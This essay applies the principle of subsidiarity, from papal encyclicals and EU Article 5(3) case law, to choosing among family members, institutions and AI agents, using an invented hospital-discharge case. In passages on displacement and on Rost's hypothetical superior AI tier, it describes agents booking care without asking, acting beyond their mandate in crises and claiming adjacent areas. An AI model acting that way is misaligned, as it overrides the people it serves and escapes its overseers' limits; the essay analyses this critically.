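# Deciding Which Agent Should Act: Subsidiarity in Systems of People, Institutions and AI Agents

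## The question and the principle of subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level able to do it, and that higher levels should support that level rather than replace it. Catholic social teaching gave the idea its best-known form, and the European Union later wrote a version into its treaties to limit its own law-making. "Lower" means closer to the need and to the people who live with the result, while "higher" means more distant, usually with wider reach or more resources, and neither term refers to intelligence. The people who developed the principle had families, guilds, towns and states in mind, but the same question of which one should act when several could also arises when some of the candidates are AI systems.

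In an invented case, a woman of 84 has recovered from a broken hip well enough to leave hospital but cannot yet wash, cook or climb stairs alone. Somebody has to arrange home care before Friday. She could ring a home-care agency herself. Her daughter, who lives twenty minutes away and works shifts, could do it for her. So could the ward nurse, who has watched her try to walk. The family's AI assistant has access to the daughter's calendar and can telephone agencies. The hospital's AI scheduling agent can book a contracted agency in minutes. The insurer's AI system can check which hours of care the policy covers and place an order directly. The town's care office runs a home-help service with a waiting list.

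All seven could arrange the care, but four questions remain. Who may act? The patient may have agreed that her daughter can speak for her, but may never have agreed that her insurer can choose who comes into her bedroom. Who must act? A hospital might have a duty not to send her home to an empty house, whatever the daughter is willing to do. Who decides who may act and who must: the patient, a contract, a court, or whichever system books first? And who answers for the result if the carer does not turn up and the patient falls? The answers can easily differ. The daughter may have permission without a duty, and the scheduling agent may make a booking for which the hospital has to answer.

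An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own series of steps and using tools such as a browser, a telephone line or a booking system. A system that rings care agencies, compares their replies and signs up one of them is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only lists the agencies is not. An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a job into parts and assigns them to other agents. The hospital's scheduling agent would be an orchestrator if it passed transport, equipment and home care to separate agents and combined the results. A multi-agent system is any group of agents working on connected tasks, whether or not they share an owner or a purpose. The family's assistant, the hospital's agent and the insurer's system would form one once they began exchanging messages about this patient, even if nobody had designed it.

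### From reserve troops to Maastricht

The philosophy chapter of *Varieties of European Subsidiarity*, a book from E-International Relations, says that the Latin *subsidium* means help or support, particularly from reserve troops, who come forward when the front line gives way. *Subsidiarity as a Principle of Governance* (2001), by the American legal scholar Robert K. Vischer, says that the word means to "seat" a service as close to the need as is feasible. The first account is more likely to be the correct etymology, but later writers have wanted both help and nearness from the principle.

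The idea is much older than its name. *Subsidiarity* (Follesdal, 2025) describes versions of it from several continents, including one that applies directly to the woman in the hospital. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, held that the family should be the first to look after people who cannot care for themselves, then the community around the family, and the ruler only when both had failed. The ruler should keep granaries as a last resort for orphans and for old people without spouses or children, and keep taxes low enough that people could still carry out their own duties. The Song and Ming dynasties did keep such granaries and punished officials who neglected them, but Follesdal notes that rulers in general paid Mencius little attention.

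The modern Catholic tradition of subsidiarity begins with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII's encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine) on capital and labour. Leo wrote it after the old workers' guilds had been abolished and nothing had replaced them. He held that "the State must not absorb the individual or the family", but that a family in "exceeding distress", with no prospect of getting out of it, should receive public aid. He also held that public authority must step in against any harm that "can in no other way be met or prevented", but go no further than the remedy requires. The encyclical contains most of the later principle, though not the word "subsidiarity". Leo rested the family's independence largely on the father's authority, which already shows a problem that critics still raise, that subsidiarity protects whoever rules the smaller unit.

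Forty years later, in *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI (1931) supplied the wording that people now quote. He writes that the associations that once stood between the individual and the State had collapsed, and that the State, having taken over all their burdens, was "overwhelmed and crushed" by them. In paragraph 79 he concedes that changed conditions have put many tasks beyond small associations, but he still calls it an injustice to hand a larger and higher body "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". Social activity should help the members of the social body "and never destroy and absorb them". In paragraph 80 he argues that leaving lesser matters to subordinate groups also benefits the State, because it frees the State for the work that it alone can do, "directing, watching, urging, restraining". He also reports the fear that, under a new system of state-controlled syndicates,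 plainly Fascist Italy's, the State "is substituting itself for free activity" when it should limit itself to necessary and adequate assistance.

The higher level must therefore not take over what the lower level can do, and must help where the lower level cannot cope. E-International Relations calls these duties negative and positive subsidiarity. Pius's test in paragraph 79 is whether the lesser body can do the task, so a State has no claim to a village school just because it would run the school a little better than the village does. Helping is also different from taking over. By analogy, a nurse who gives the daughter the numbers of two reliable agencies has helped her, but a scheduling agent that books one of them before anybody has spoken to her has taken over the task, even if the booking is good.

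Subsidiarity entered European law by a partly separate route. In 1984 the European Parliament adopted a draft treaty under which the Union would take on tasks that it could carry out more effectively than the Member States acting separately. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, applied a similar criterion to environmental policy without naming it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which founded the European Union, named the principle and, in Article 3b, applied it to every area outside the exclusive competence of what was then the European Community. Its supporters wanted to restrain centralisation at a time when the treaties did not clearly divide powers. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties*, a book chapter, warns against treating the clause as papal doctrine written into law, because Europe might well have reached a similar rule without the encyclical and because the legal version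 is narrower, covering public bodies but not families, churches and associations. The popes never narrowed their version in that way, and an encyclical of 2026 addresses AI.

### What Article 5(3) requires

The current wording of the EU's subsidiarity principle comes from the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 and is in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, under *Title I Common Provisions*. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* divides it into three preconditions, all of which the Union must meet before it acts.

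First, the matter must lie outside the Union's exclusive competence, the areas where only the Union may legislate. The principle therefore applies in shared areas such as the environment, transport, energy and consumer protection.

Under the insufficiency test, the Union may act only if the Member States cannot sufficiently achieve the aims of the proposed action, "either at central level or at regional and local level". The Maastricht text did not mention regions or localities. On a natural reading, their inclusion means that a national government's failure is not enough to justify Union action if regional or local authorities could achieve the aims.

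Under the added-value test, the Union must be able to achieve the aims better than the member states can, "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The advantage has to come from the size of the problem or the way the consequences spread, so a higher level that is merely richer or quicker does not obviously qualify.

A proposal to act at the higher level has to pass both tests: the lower level cannot do the job well enough, and the higher level would do it better. The Maastricht text joined the two with "and can therefore", as if the second followed from the first. The Lisbon text replaced this with "but can rather". *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* doubts that the change altered anything, because the guidelines of 1992 and the protocol of 1997 already required both tests. "Therefore" was still the wrong word, because the lower level's failure does not show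 that the higher level would do better. If the daughter cannot find a carer by Friday, the insurer's system may not be able to either.

How much the insufficiency test restrains action depends on who states the aim. The same chapter gives the example of a proposal on the presumption of innocence in criminal trials, whose stated objective was "common minimum rules". That objective would fail if a single Member State did not adopt the rules, so the proposal passes the test almost automatically. Something similar could happen on the ward, though only by analogy, since Article 5 binds only the Union. If the aim is care that suits this woman, her daughter may well be able to achieve it, but if the aim is to put every discharge through one booking record by noon, only the hospital's agent can. Commentators also disagree about whose failure counts. Some would let the Union act as soon as one Member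 State lacks the means, while others ask what the States could each do on their own. A similar question arises for the patient if her daughter, a neighbour and a town care office could manage together but none could manage alone, because it is unclear whether they count as able.

The Union's institutions answer these questions first, and the Court of Justice leaves them wide discretion. Article 5(3) does not expressly oblige the Union to act when a proposal meets both tests. The drafters turned one of the two duties in *Quadragesimo Anno*, the duty not to absorb, into a legal condition, but omitted the other, the duty to help, from the clause.

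Article 5 also contains two principles that people often confuse with subsidiarity. Conferral concerns whether a body has the power to act. The Union has only the competences that the Member States have given it in the treaties, and the rest stay with them. Proportionality concerns how far a body may go once it acts. The content and form of Union action must not exceed what the treaties' aims require. Subsidiarity comes between the two and concerns whether a body that has the power should use it or leave the matter to a lower level. In the hospital example, conferral would rule out the insurer's system if the patient had never allowed it to choose her carer, even if it chose better than anybody else. Proportionality would let the hospital's agent book three days of emergency care but not sign her up for a year. Not all lawyers separate the three this way. Some treat conferral as the first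 step of the subsidiarity test, and some national parliaments have objected on grounds of subsidiarity when their complaint was about how burdensome a law was.

### Performance or self-government

People who accept all of this wording can still disagree about what the principle is for. On one reading, it is a rule about performance. The task should go to whoever will do it best, and the closer level should be considered first because it usually knows more. On the other reading, the principle protects self-government. People and communities have a claim to run what they are able to run, even if this means somewhat worse performance.

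The treaty texts contain support for both. The phrase "better achieved" concerns performance, while the preamble to the Maastricht Treaty refers to decisions "taken as closely as possible to the citizen", with no condition about results. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* reports a reading by the legal scholars Damian Chalmers, Gareth Davies and Giorgio Monti in which the two tests have different criteria. In their reading, insufficiency depends on a Member State's own sense of what it can do for itself, including whether the measure belongs to a tradition it values, and effectiveness matters only in the added-value test.

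Some scholars of the Catholic sources think the performance reading misses the point entirely. *Subsidiarity and Social Pluralism* treats the slogan "lowest level possible" as a misunderstanding. On this account, the original doctrine holds that society contains many kinds of community, each governing its own sphere, and a family is not a subordinate office to which the State delegates work. Cahill (2017), in *Theorizing subsidiarity*, likewise challenges sorting everything into higher and lower. The objection has some force on the ward, where the nurse and the daughter do not belong to a single hierarchy. "Higher" and "lower" are still useful for describing distance from the need, provided nobody mistakes them for a chain of command.

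Suppose the hospital's agent would book a competent agency in four minutes, and that its bookings lead to fewer missed visits than families' own arrangements do. The daughter would take two days and would pick a carer who is good enough and whom her mother likes. A defender of self-government would leave the job with the daughter, as would anyone applying the insufficiency test strictly, because she can do it. A defender of performance would reply that "sufficiently" has no fixed value, and that missed visits matter a great deal to somebody who cannot get to the toilet alone. That reply is fair, but its weight depends on how much better the agent's bookings are, which no wording of the principle can settle in advance.

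Self-government raises its own difficulty, because the daughter and the patient are different people. Follesdal distinguishes between conceptions of subsidiarity that protect the smaller unit's immunity and those that promote the interests of the people in it. He finds the second kind easier to justify, but observes that it gives subsidiarity weaker support. Under that kind, the closer unit keeps the task only as long as that serves the person. If the patient would rather be washed by a stranger from the town's care office than by her daughter, a rule that protects the family as a unit leads to the wrong decision.

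Da Silva, in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, doubts that the principle can allocate powers by itself. He points out that many arguments about authority show only that a body is the kind of thing that could hold some power. A province and a city may both have a good claim to control language policy, so choosing between them requires a further reason. Subsidiarity would favour the closer body. But Da Silva argues that whenever the principle gives concrete guidance, the guidance comes from other interests, such as liberty, culture or efficiency. Appealing to subsidiarity as well is then redundant, and it is misleading where those interests do not favour the closer body.

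That objection is hard to answer if subsidiarity is meant to settle where a power should finally rest. It does less damage if subsidiarity is a rule about the burden of proof, which Follesdal describes as a "rebuttable presumption" for the more local unit. Presumptions matter most when the evidence is thin or late. If nobody has shown by Friday that the hospital's agent would do better, the daughter keeps the job. E-International Relations identifies an unsolved problem, which is who judges whether the reasons for moving a task upwards are good ones. The presumption does very little to protect the daughter's role if the hospital's agent may decide that for itself.

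### Displacement and abandonment

Displacement happens when a higher or more capable agent takes over what a closer one could do, so that the closer one loses the role, the skill or the institution. One booking by the hospital's agent might only spare the daughter a phone call she was glad to avoid. After several, she no longer knows which agencies are any good, and the nurse has stopped asking families what they can manage. If referrals dry up, the town may close its home-help service. The insufficiency test then gives a different result, because the lower level really can no longer cope. This is an inference from the structure of the test, not a finding about hospitals, but it matches the pattern Pius XI described, in which the State takes over the work of associations that no longer exist. European law produces a similar effect through a formal rule. In areas of shared competence, as the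 European Parliament explains, the Member States may act only to the extent that the Union has not, so each Union measure narrows what they may still do.

Abandonment is the opposite failure, in which the closer agent cannot cope and nobody steps in. The hospital's agent closes the file because the record lists a daughter. The insurer's system waits for a request, and the care office never receives a referral. The daughter, who is working nights that week, assumes the hospital has arranged help. The woman goes home to an empty flat because each of them has left the matter to somebody else with a better claim to act.

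A principle that higher levels should hold back can serve as an excuse for this. Vischer was writing as subsidiarity entered American politics with George W. Bush's "compassionate conservatism", and some in the United States have since used the word to argue for slashing welfare programmes. JSRI's *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, from a Jesuit research institute in New Orleans, calls that use wrong. The texts support this judgement, since both Leo and Pius put the duty to help beside the duty not to absorb. But the worry remains even when the principle is read correctly. E-International Relations points out that handing power to smaller units also hands them responsibility and relieves the centre of it. It cites the argument that welfare states centralised because only at the national level did the interests of the disadvantaged carry enough weight to overcome local elites.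 A patient with a capable daughter nearby loses little under a rule that favours the family, but one whose daughter lives abroad, or who has no daughter, depends on somebody further away having a duty to notice when help is needed.

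## Whether a rule for governments fits people and AI agents

Pius XI put the State at the top of his order, and the governments at Maastricht put the Union there. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV keeps the principle but writes that in the digital world the highest level "is not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors" (paragraph 71). These companies hold the expertise and the data, and they set the terms on which other people get access, visibility and economic opportunity. He asks for independent checks on them, transparency about their algorithms, fair access to data and avenues for recourse. In paragraph 72 he makes States responsible for rules that let schools, associations and local communities have a say in decisions about employment, services and data. He does not consider oversight after the fact enough, and in paragraph 109 he calls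 for communities to be able to make choices and corrections themselves before somebody elsewhere has fixed the standards.

Leo is writing about platforms. He places an actor at a higher level if it has practical power over the conditions of everyday life, whether or not it holds public office. In these paragraphs he does not discuss how to choose among a daughter, an assistant and a scheduling agent who could all make the same phone call. Using his criterion to assign tasks among agents is therefore an inference from the encyclical.

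Two writers have extended subsidiarity in different directions. Scheirer (2026), in *The Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals*, reads it as a call to put control of AI as close as possible to the people who use it. The phrase he quotes comes from paragraph 70, which is about welfare and participation in general, but his reading is fair given what follows. Scheirer, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, wants open-source systems that a parent could set to refuse a child's homework. He also reports that a group of scholars convened by the Vatican proposed that a chatbot could decline to decide questions about its user's personal relationships. Such settings give people control over what an AI system will do for them but don't settle whether the system or a person should do a given job.

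Mercer (2026), in *Subsidiarity: A New Intellectual Virtue?*, argues that individuals also breach the principle when they choose to hand their own intellectual work to AI. On this view, the lower level can break the rule by giving its work away, even if no higher level tries to take it. Mercer's argument is based on education, where the purpose of the work is for students to do the thinking themselves. It applies better to a student's essay than to the daughter's calls to care agencies, since making those calls would add little to her inner freedom.

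### Local stewards and a superior tier

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, apply the rule more directly. Their project, Civic AI, proposes many small AI systems in place of a few general ones. It calls each a kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. The community that uses a kami governs it and can shut it down. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* traces their approach to the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another.

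Civic AI's sixth principle applies something like subsidiarity to AI agents. Each agent has a stated purpose, caps on its computing power and reach, and a date on which it stops. It needs new authority and local consent to widen its scope. It escalates only when it cannot handle a threat to safety or livelihood, and it logs the reason and the duration. In the project's example, a flood-relief agent has a six-week licence. When a housing problem crosses a boundary, the agent passes it to a regional steward, and in the sixth week it hands its maps and records to the housing office and switches off.

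This is a design, and the flood agent illustrates how it should work. Tang and Green's team also concede, in the Civic AI list of questions and answers, that two institutional questions are still open: who draws the boundaries of "local", and who has authority to escalate. That is a large concession, because nobody can apply "local first" until somebody has drawn the boundary.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a hypothetical case in which the higher tier is a single superintelligent AI system, more capable than any human institution. The system has a limited mandate within a structure of government, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it is at least trying to do what its mandate requires. Rost argues that its scope would still grow in three ways. Legislatures would see it perform well and give it further areas through proper votes.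 In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it would act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards because the action helped. And because hard problems are connected, a system that can see the connections would have a reason to claim neighbouring areas for the sake of coordination.

Rost pairs each route with a remedy: constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis protocols that people write in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. On this account, better institutions might solve the problem of scope. Rost is more pessimistic about legitimacy, because citizens cannot judge reasons they are unable to follow.

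None of the routes seems to need a superintelligence. By analogy, families on the ward could gladly hand over their bookings, one family at a time. During a winter bed shortage, the hospital's agent might start booking without asking. Transport, equipment and home care affect one another, so the agent that arranges transport would have grounds for arranging all three.

Rost requires "demonstrated incapacity" at the lower level before a task moves up, and then holds that a sufficiently capable AI system would trivially satisfy this condition across an ever wider range of problems. That conclusion follows only if the standard for sufficient performance rises to match the best performer available. A better performer does not make anyone else incapable, which is why the job stayed with the daughter under the strict insufficiency test. In practice the standard often does rise, because people who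 have seen a better service tend to stop regarding the old one as good enough.

### What counts as lower

The family's AI assistant is on the daughter's phone, but a company on another continent may be running it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts, and its delegator, who gives it the task. Here the daughter is the delegator, her mother is arguably the principal, and the company has the owner's powers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also focuses on control, sorting systems by which organisation sets the agents' objectives and permissions and controls the machinery they run on. The phone's location is irrelevant under either scheme.

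It is probably better to assign a level to each decision than to the assistant as a whole. If the daughter gives it three agencies to ring and tells it to stop before signing anything, she controls what happens, and the assistant belongs at her level. If the company chooses which agencies appear in a search, or takes a fee for putting one first, that choice belongs to the highest level in Leo's sense. Software she could inspect and configure, of the kind Scheirer wants, would move more of these decisions down to her.

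The daughter may be unable to tell which kind of decision she is looking at. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a legal remedy, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, which would require an AI agent to explain how its actions promote the user's interests. The law would then presume that the assistant serves the company until somebody showed otherwise. The paper also raises the problem of subagents. If the assistant engages a second agent to compare prices, does that agent owe disclosure only to the assistant, or also to the daughter? Without a duty to disclose to her, a system that looks local could send most of its work to agents she knows nothing about.

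A separate question is whether an AI agent can itself have a claim to a role. Suppose the town's care office uses a small AI agent to answer calls, and the hospital's more powerful agent could take over its work. Leo XIV derives subsidiarity from each person's responsibility for his or her own life, and he holds in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for consequences. Civic AI reaches a similar position from engineering, where a component is retired and the public duty to provide the service passes to a successor. On both accounts, subsidiarity gives the small agent no claim to keep its work. The town's residents might still lose a good deal in the change, because they could question the care office and change how it worked.

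Even if some AI systems have interests of their own, as someone who rejects Leo's view of machine minds could argue, an interest in being treated well does not amount to a claim to arrange home care. People's interests do not entitle them to every job they could do, either. For the rest of the argument, then, an AI agent can occupy a lower level and be the right one to act, but the claim to keep the task there belongs to the people it serves.

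### If AI does nearly everything better

The choice between performance and self-government matters far more once AI agents are among the candidates. The argument runs as follows.

1. The performance reading gives a task to whoever will do it best.
2. AI agents come to do nearly every task better than the people close to it, including tasks that depend on local knowledge.
3. The performance reading then gives AI agents nearly every task.
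4. The self-government reading lets people keep what they can run, even if AI would run it better.
5. So if the second step holds, only the self-government reading still protects a role for people.

Rost comes close to this in observing that one side of subsidiarity, allocating tasks by effectiveness, supports a higher AI tier, while the other, self-determination, counts against it.

One possible weakness of central systems is that they need a great deal of modelling and computation, so the most capable agent will often be the wrong one for a small task. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) asks whether a superintelligent agent with the job of advancing human knowledge should also regulate every home thermostat. The computation needed is a reason not to give everything to a single system, but it is little reason to give tasks to people, because an AI agent that needs less computation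 could regulate the thermostat.

The strict insufficiency test is a better candidate for a third way, since it protects the daughter for as long as the standard stays where it is. But there has to be a reason to keep the standard there when a better service is available. One possible reason is that she has a claim to the job, which is the self-government argument again. Another is that a society needs some people who can still do the work if the AI system fails, and Rost warns that one superior tier would be a single point of failure. This second reason concerns long-run performance. It would justify keeping some families practised, much as a navy might keep some officers who can navigate by the stars, but it gives this particular daughter no claim. The fifth step therefore survives with a small correction, which is that performance may justify keeping a reserve of human ability without protecting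 any one person's role.

The obvious objection is that this would harm the people who most need good service, for example through missed visits on the ward. Rost calls the appeal to better outcomes the strongest case for AI governance and warns against dismissing it.

The reply depends largely on who holds the claim. The care is the patient's, so she can hand over the job of arranging it. If she wants the hospital's agent to book everything, letting it do so both respects her self-government and serves her well. The agent can also help her without taking over. Leo XIV writes that subsidiarity "does not justify the State's disengagement", and that without solidarity it ends up protecting particular interests. He also approves of tools that help people anticipate and organise care while leaving them their freedom and judgement. So the hospital's agent could give the daughter its records of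 which agencies miss visits and keep a place open in case her own arrangement fell through.

Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring from somebody's greater knowledge that they have authority over others. Civic AI argues that people have standing in decisions because those decisions affect their lives, even where their participation would not improve the result. And if the case for letting an agent act rests on better outcomes, somebody has to be able to check those outcomes independently. Families who have stopped arranging care, for example, would have little to compare the agent's bookings with.

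Even so, help sometimes leaves a person with poorer care than a takeover would, for the sake of respecting a claim to manage that care. A patient with a clear mind can accept that for herself. This reply is much weaker when a patient has advanced dementia and her daughter decides for her, because the daughter has control but the patient suffers when visits are missed. In such cases, a firm minimum standard of care should come before the family's wish to manage.

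### Who sets the aim

All this assumes that everybody agrees on what good care would be. In *Subsidiarity: The wrong idea, in the wrong place, at the wrong time*, the legal scholar Gareth Davies (2006) argues that the European principle fails because it rests on the same kind of assumption. The test takes the higher level's goals as given and is used only to decide who should carry them out. The Member States get what Davies calls "a right to employment in Community service", but no say over what the service is for.

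Davies uses the example of a common European contract code, meant to remove the difficulty that differing contract laws cause for trade. No State can achieve this alone, just as no State can set common minimum rules for criminal trials, so the code passes the subsidiarity test however much legal tradition it displaces. The same reasoning would allow a common school curriculum, and Davies adds, provocatively, that subsidiarity gives no reason against making English the language of the Union. The code would fail the test if the States already achieved its goal "sufficiently". Davies thinks it strains that word to say they do, even given how much they would lose under the code, because they hardly achieve the goal at all.

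Such cases call for weighing, which Davies finds in the third part of the proportionality test, sometimes called true proportionality. Under the first two parts, a court checks whether a measure contributes to its goal and whether it goes further than necessary. Under the third, it decides whether the goal is worth the damage. Two police officers on every street corner, with cameras everywhere, might be the only way to end street crime completely, but would still be disproportionate. Davies wants the Court to weigh national autonomy in this way, but admits that judges dislike ranking one policy above another and that States would claim all sorts of technical rules were precious to their culture.

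Davies traces the flaw to the principle's origins in a Church whose members are supposed to share its goals. This part of the explanation is open to dispute, because some scholars of the Catholic sources hold that each community governs its own sphere. Davies's criticism of the legal test still seems right, and it applies more strongly to AI agents. A Member State has its own aims to set against the Union's, whereas an organisation that runs an AI agent writes the agent's objective and can choose one that no family could achieve, such as the hospital's single booking record.

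### A reconstructed test and the hospital case

The following test combines the two halves of Article 5(3) with the principle of conferral, Davies's weighing, Rost's demand for limits on scope and the Civic AI rules on logging and expiry. None of these sources sets it out in this form, and applying it to AI agents is an inference.

1. The person who will live with the result states what she needs. She and whoever owes her a duty of care fix a minimum standard before anybody compares candidates.
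2. Exclude every candidate that neither she nor the law has allowed to act.
3. Rank the rest by who controls the decision in question, ignoring where the software runs.
4. Start with the closest. If that candidate can meet the standard in time, alone or with the help on offer, it keeps the task and the others help. If not, try the next.
5. Move the task to a higher level only if the candidate there would do better because of its scale or reach.
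6. Weigh the gain against what the closer people would lose in control and practice, and take the smallest step that meets the standard.
7. Record the reason, name a person or institution that answers for the result, and set a date for handing the task back. If nobody has taken the task by a fixed hour, the institution with a duty to act must take it.

Suppose it is Wednesday morning and the woman with the broken hip is due home on Friday. She wants to wash and eat in her own flat, with the same one or two carers each time. She and the ward nurse agree that she needs two visits a day, and that somebody will come within two hours if a visit falls through. She has authorised her daughter to speak for her, and has agreed that the hospital may arrange care if the family cannot. She has never allowed her insurer to choose a carer, so the insurer's system may confirm which hours the policy covers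 but may not order care.

The patient could make the calls herself, but she is tired and asks her daughter to do it. The assistant counts as the daughter's when it makes the calls she tells it to make, but its ranking of agencies is the company's, so she has it use the nurse's list instead. She needs two days, which is just fast enough, and the assistant can make calls while she is on shift. The hospital's agent could finish in four minutes, but its greater speed doesn't matter at the fourth step. The agent sends her its figures on missed visits and holds a provisional place until four o'clock on Thursday. The daughter keeps the task, so the fifth and sixth steps aren't needed.

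Suppose the daughter is working nights, both agencies on the list are full, and there is no carer by four on Thursday. The town's care office has a three-week wait. The hospital's agent passes the fifth step because its contracts with a dozen agencies give it an advantage of scale. Under the sixth, it books care only from Friday to the following Wednesday, not for as long as the policy lasts, and leaves the patient free to refuse a carer. The discharge manager is accountable for the booking. On Monday the daughter starts looking again, with a note of the carers her mother liked. If there were no daughter, the four o'clock deadline would still require the hospital to act, and the hospital could not close the file by assuming that a relative was arranging care.

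The first step matters more than it appears to. Suppose that agencies chosen by families miss one visit in twelve and the hospital's miss one in fifty. Under the standard that the patient and the nurse agreed on, the daughter's choice passes if the agency can promise a replacement within two hours. If the hospital had set the standard alone, at one missed visit in fifty, it would have reserved the job for its own agent, and Davies's objection would apply in full.

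The test also covers only one patient at a time, so it can't detect Rost's first route. Forty families in a row might willingly hand over the booking, and every case would pass, while the care office lost its referrals and closed. To catch that, the hospital would have to count how many tasks return to families on the date set for handing them back, and someone outside the hospital would have to look at the number.

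## How the European Union's courts and parliaments have applied the test

The European Union already has outside checks of the kind the hospital would need. The Court of Justice can annul a Union law that breaches Article 5(3). Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, national parliaments have also been able to object to a proposal before it becomes law. The Union, as the higher level, has nearly always won under both checks.

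In *Subsidiarity vs. Autonomy in the EU*, an article from the early 2020s, the legal scholar Carlo Panara counted 44 cases since 1993 in which the Court dealt with subsidiarity. The Court did not annul a Union act on that ground in any of them. The total overstates how often anyone has seriously challenged an act on that ground, because it includes cases about national and regional rules and cases about whether the institutions had explained their reasoning. Panara reports that Antonio Estella found 13 cases in 2002, and that Paul Craig found only 10 real challenges in 2012.

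In at least one later case, the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, also found no breach of subsidiarity. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) describes the October 2024 judgment, which concerned a complaint by the packaging company Crown Holdings after the Commission took over a competition case from a national authority. The case was easy because the national authority had itself asked the Commission to step in. Crown appealed the judgment.

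### From working hours to menthol cigarettes

The United Kingdom brought the first challenge to a Union law, against the Working Time Directive of 1993, which limited weekly hours and guaranteed rest periods. Its government argued that the Council, where national ministers adopt laws, had not properly shown that the problem had cross-border aspects that national law could not address, or that common action would bring clear benefits. The Court rejected this argument in a few lines in 1996. It said that the Council had found it necessary to improve workers' health and safety and to harmonise conditions, and that this aim "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action".

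The Advocate General, Philippe Léger, had reasoned in the same way. An Advocate General is an independent member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. Léger thought it "illusory to expect the Member States alone to achieve the harmonization envisaged". As Panara points out, neither he nor the judges asked whether working hours needed to be harmonised at all. The Court struck out one sentence of the directive, which favoured Sunday as the weekly day of rest, because the Council had not explained why Sunday was healthier than any other day. That ruling concerned the limits of the Union's power over health and safety, not subsidiarity.

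Germany made a narrower argument against a directive on deposit guarantee schemes, which repay savers when a bank fails. The treaties require the institutions to state the reasons for their laws, and Germany complained that the legislature had not explained how the directive complied with subsidiarity. The Court rejected the complaint in 1997. The preamble recorded that the Member States had not fully acted on an earlier Commission recommendation, and the judges accepted this as a sufficient explanation. The legislature did not have to mention the principle. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta still cites the judgment for that point in *Conclusioni dell’avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta* (2026).

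This is a very undemanding standard for giving reasons, but the reason was fairly good, because the Union had first asked the States to act and some had not. That is better evidence that action by the States was insufficient than the Council offered on working time, where the finding followed from how the aim was defined.

In 2001 the Netherlands lost a challenge to a directive on patents for biotechnological inventions. The Court again held that the States could not harmonise their laws by acting alone, but it also pointed to a cross-border effect, since the scope of patent protection immediately affects trade between them. A year later, in a case brought by British American Tobacco, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed found that the Union had a sound legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives it the power to adopt the law in question. He then wrote that "no further significance attaches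 to the principle of subsidiarity". Panara concludes from these cases that subsidiarity no longer works as a separate test, because the Court has usually settled the matter by the time it has found a legal basis.

Vodafone and other mobile operators challenged a regulation that capped the price of using a phone in another Member State. The caps covered both the wholesale prices that networks charged one another and the retail prices that customers paid, and the operators argued reasonably that national regulators could deal with retail prices. In 2010 the Court replied that the two prices depend on each other, so the legislature could legitimately regulate them together. Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro had gone further and explained why national regulators might fail. Roaming was a small part of what their own consumers bought, so it was unlikely to be a priority for them. His argument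 is a good model for the added-value test because he identified a weakness at the lower level instead of assuming that the higher level is better.

Estonia's 2015 defeat is the most relevant case for choosing among agents, because Estonia could plausibly say it was already good at the job. To cut paperwork, a 2013 directive limited what Member States could require small companies to put in their accounts. Estonia already collected company data electronically and argued that the limits would make matters worse there. The Court answered that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's competence based on the situation of one State. A State cannot overturn a Union law by pointing to its own situation, even if, in Ćapeta's summary of the case law, it is more advanced than the others in relation to the law's aim.

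By analogy, a capable daughter would lose her task because most families on the ward cope badly. A legislature may have little choice about this, since it writes one rule for everybody. But a hospital's agent deals with one patient at a time and can check whether that patient's family is coping, so the Estonian reasoning does not justify skipping the check.

Philip Morris and other companies challenged the Tobacco Products Directive of 2014, which banned menthol and other flavoured cigarettes. Poland challenged it separately, arguing among other things that only a few Member States had many menthol smokers. The Court decided both cases on the same day in May 2016. It said its task was to check whether the legislature was entitled to conclude, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union would achieve the aim better. This sounds like a closer review than that of 1996, but the Court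 again rejected the subsidiarity arguments.

The directive had two aims, easier trade and better health. The Court held that even if the States could protect health better by themselves, some would allow menthol and others would ban it, which would defeat the trade aim. Because the trade aim clearly belonged at Union level, the Union could pursue the health aim there too. Control over roaming prices had moved to Union level in much the same way. Rost's hypothetical AI system would also expand in this way.

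### Why challengers lose

The higher level chooses the aim, and the Court does not review that choice under Article 5(3). Davies identified this defect. Ćapeta accepts the rule but agrees with part of the criticism. She writes that if the legislature can name harmonisation as its aim, the test will always permit Union action. She would treat harmonisation as a tool, so the legislature would have to name the problem it wanted to solve, such as a barrier to trade, and then show that common rules were the best way to remove it.

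The terms of the comparison also favour the Union. In Ćapeta's view, the Court should compare Union action with what the States can do alone, and ignore what they could do by cooperating outside the Union's framework. She thinks it makes no sense to consider such cooperation, because the States created the Union in order to cooperate. The hospital case left a similar question open, whether a daughter, a neighbour and a town care office count as able to do a task if they can manage it only together. On Ćapeta's reasoning they would not, and the task would pass to the higher level. But her reasoning depends on Member States having votes in the Council and their citizens electing the European Parliament, and families have no seat on any body that governs the hospital's agent. Her argument therefore should not be applied to AI agents without some equivalent of those votes.

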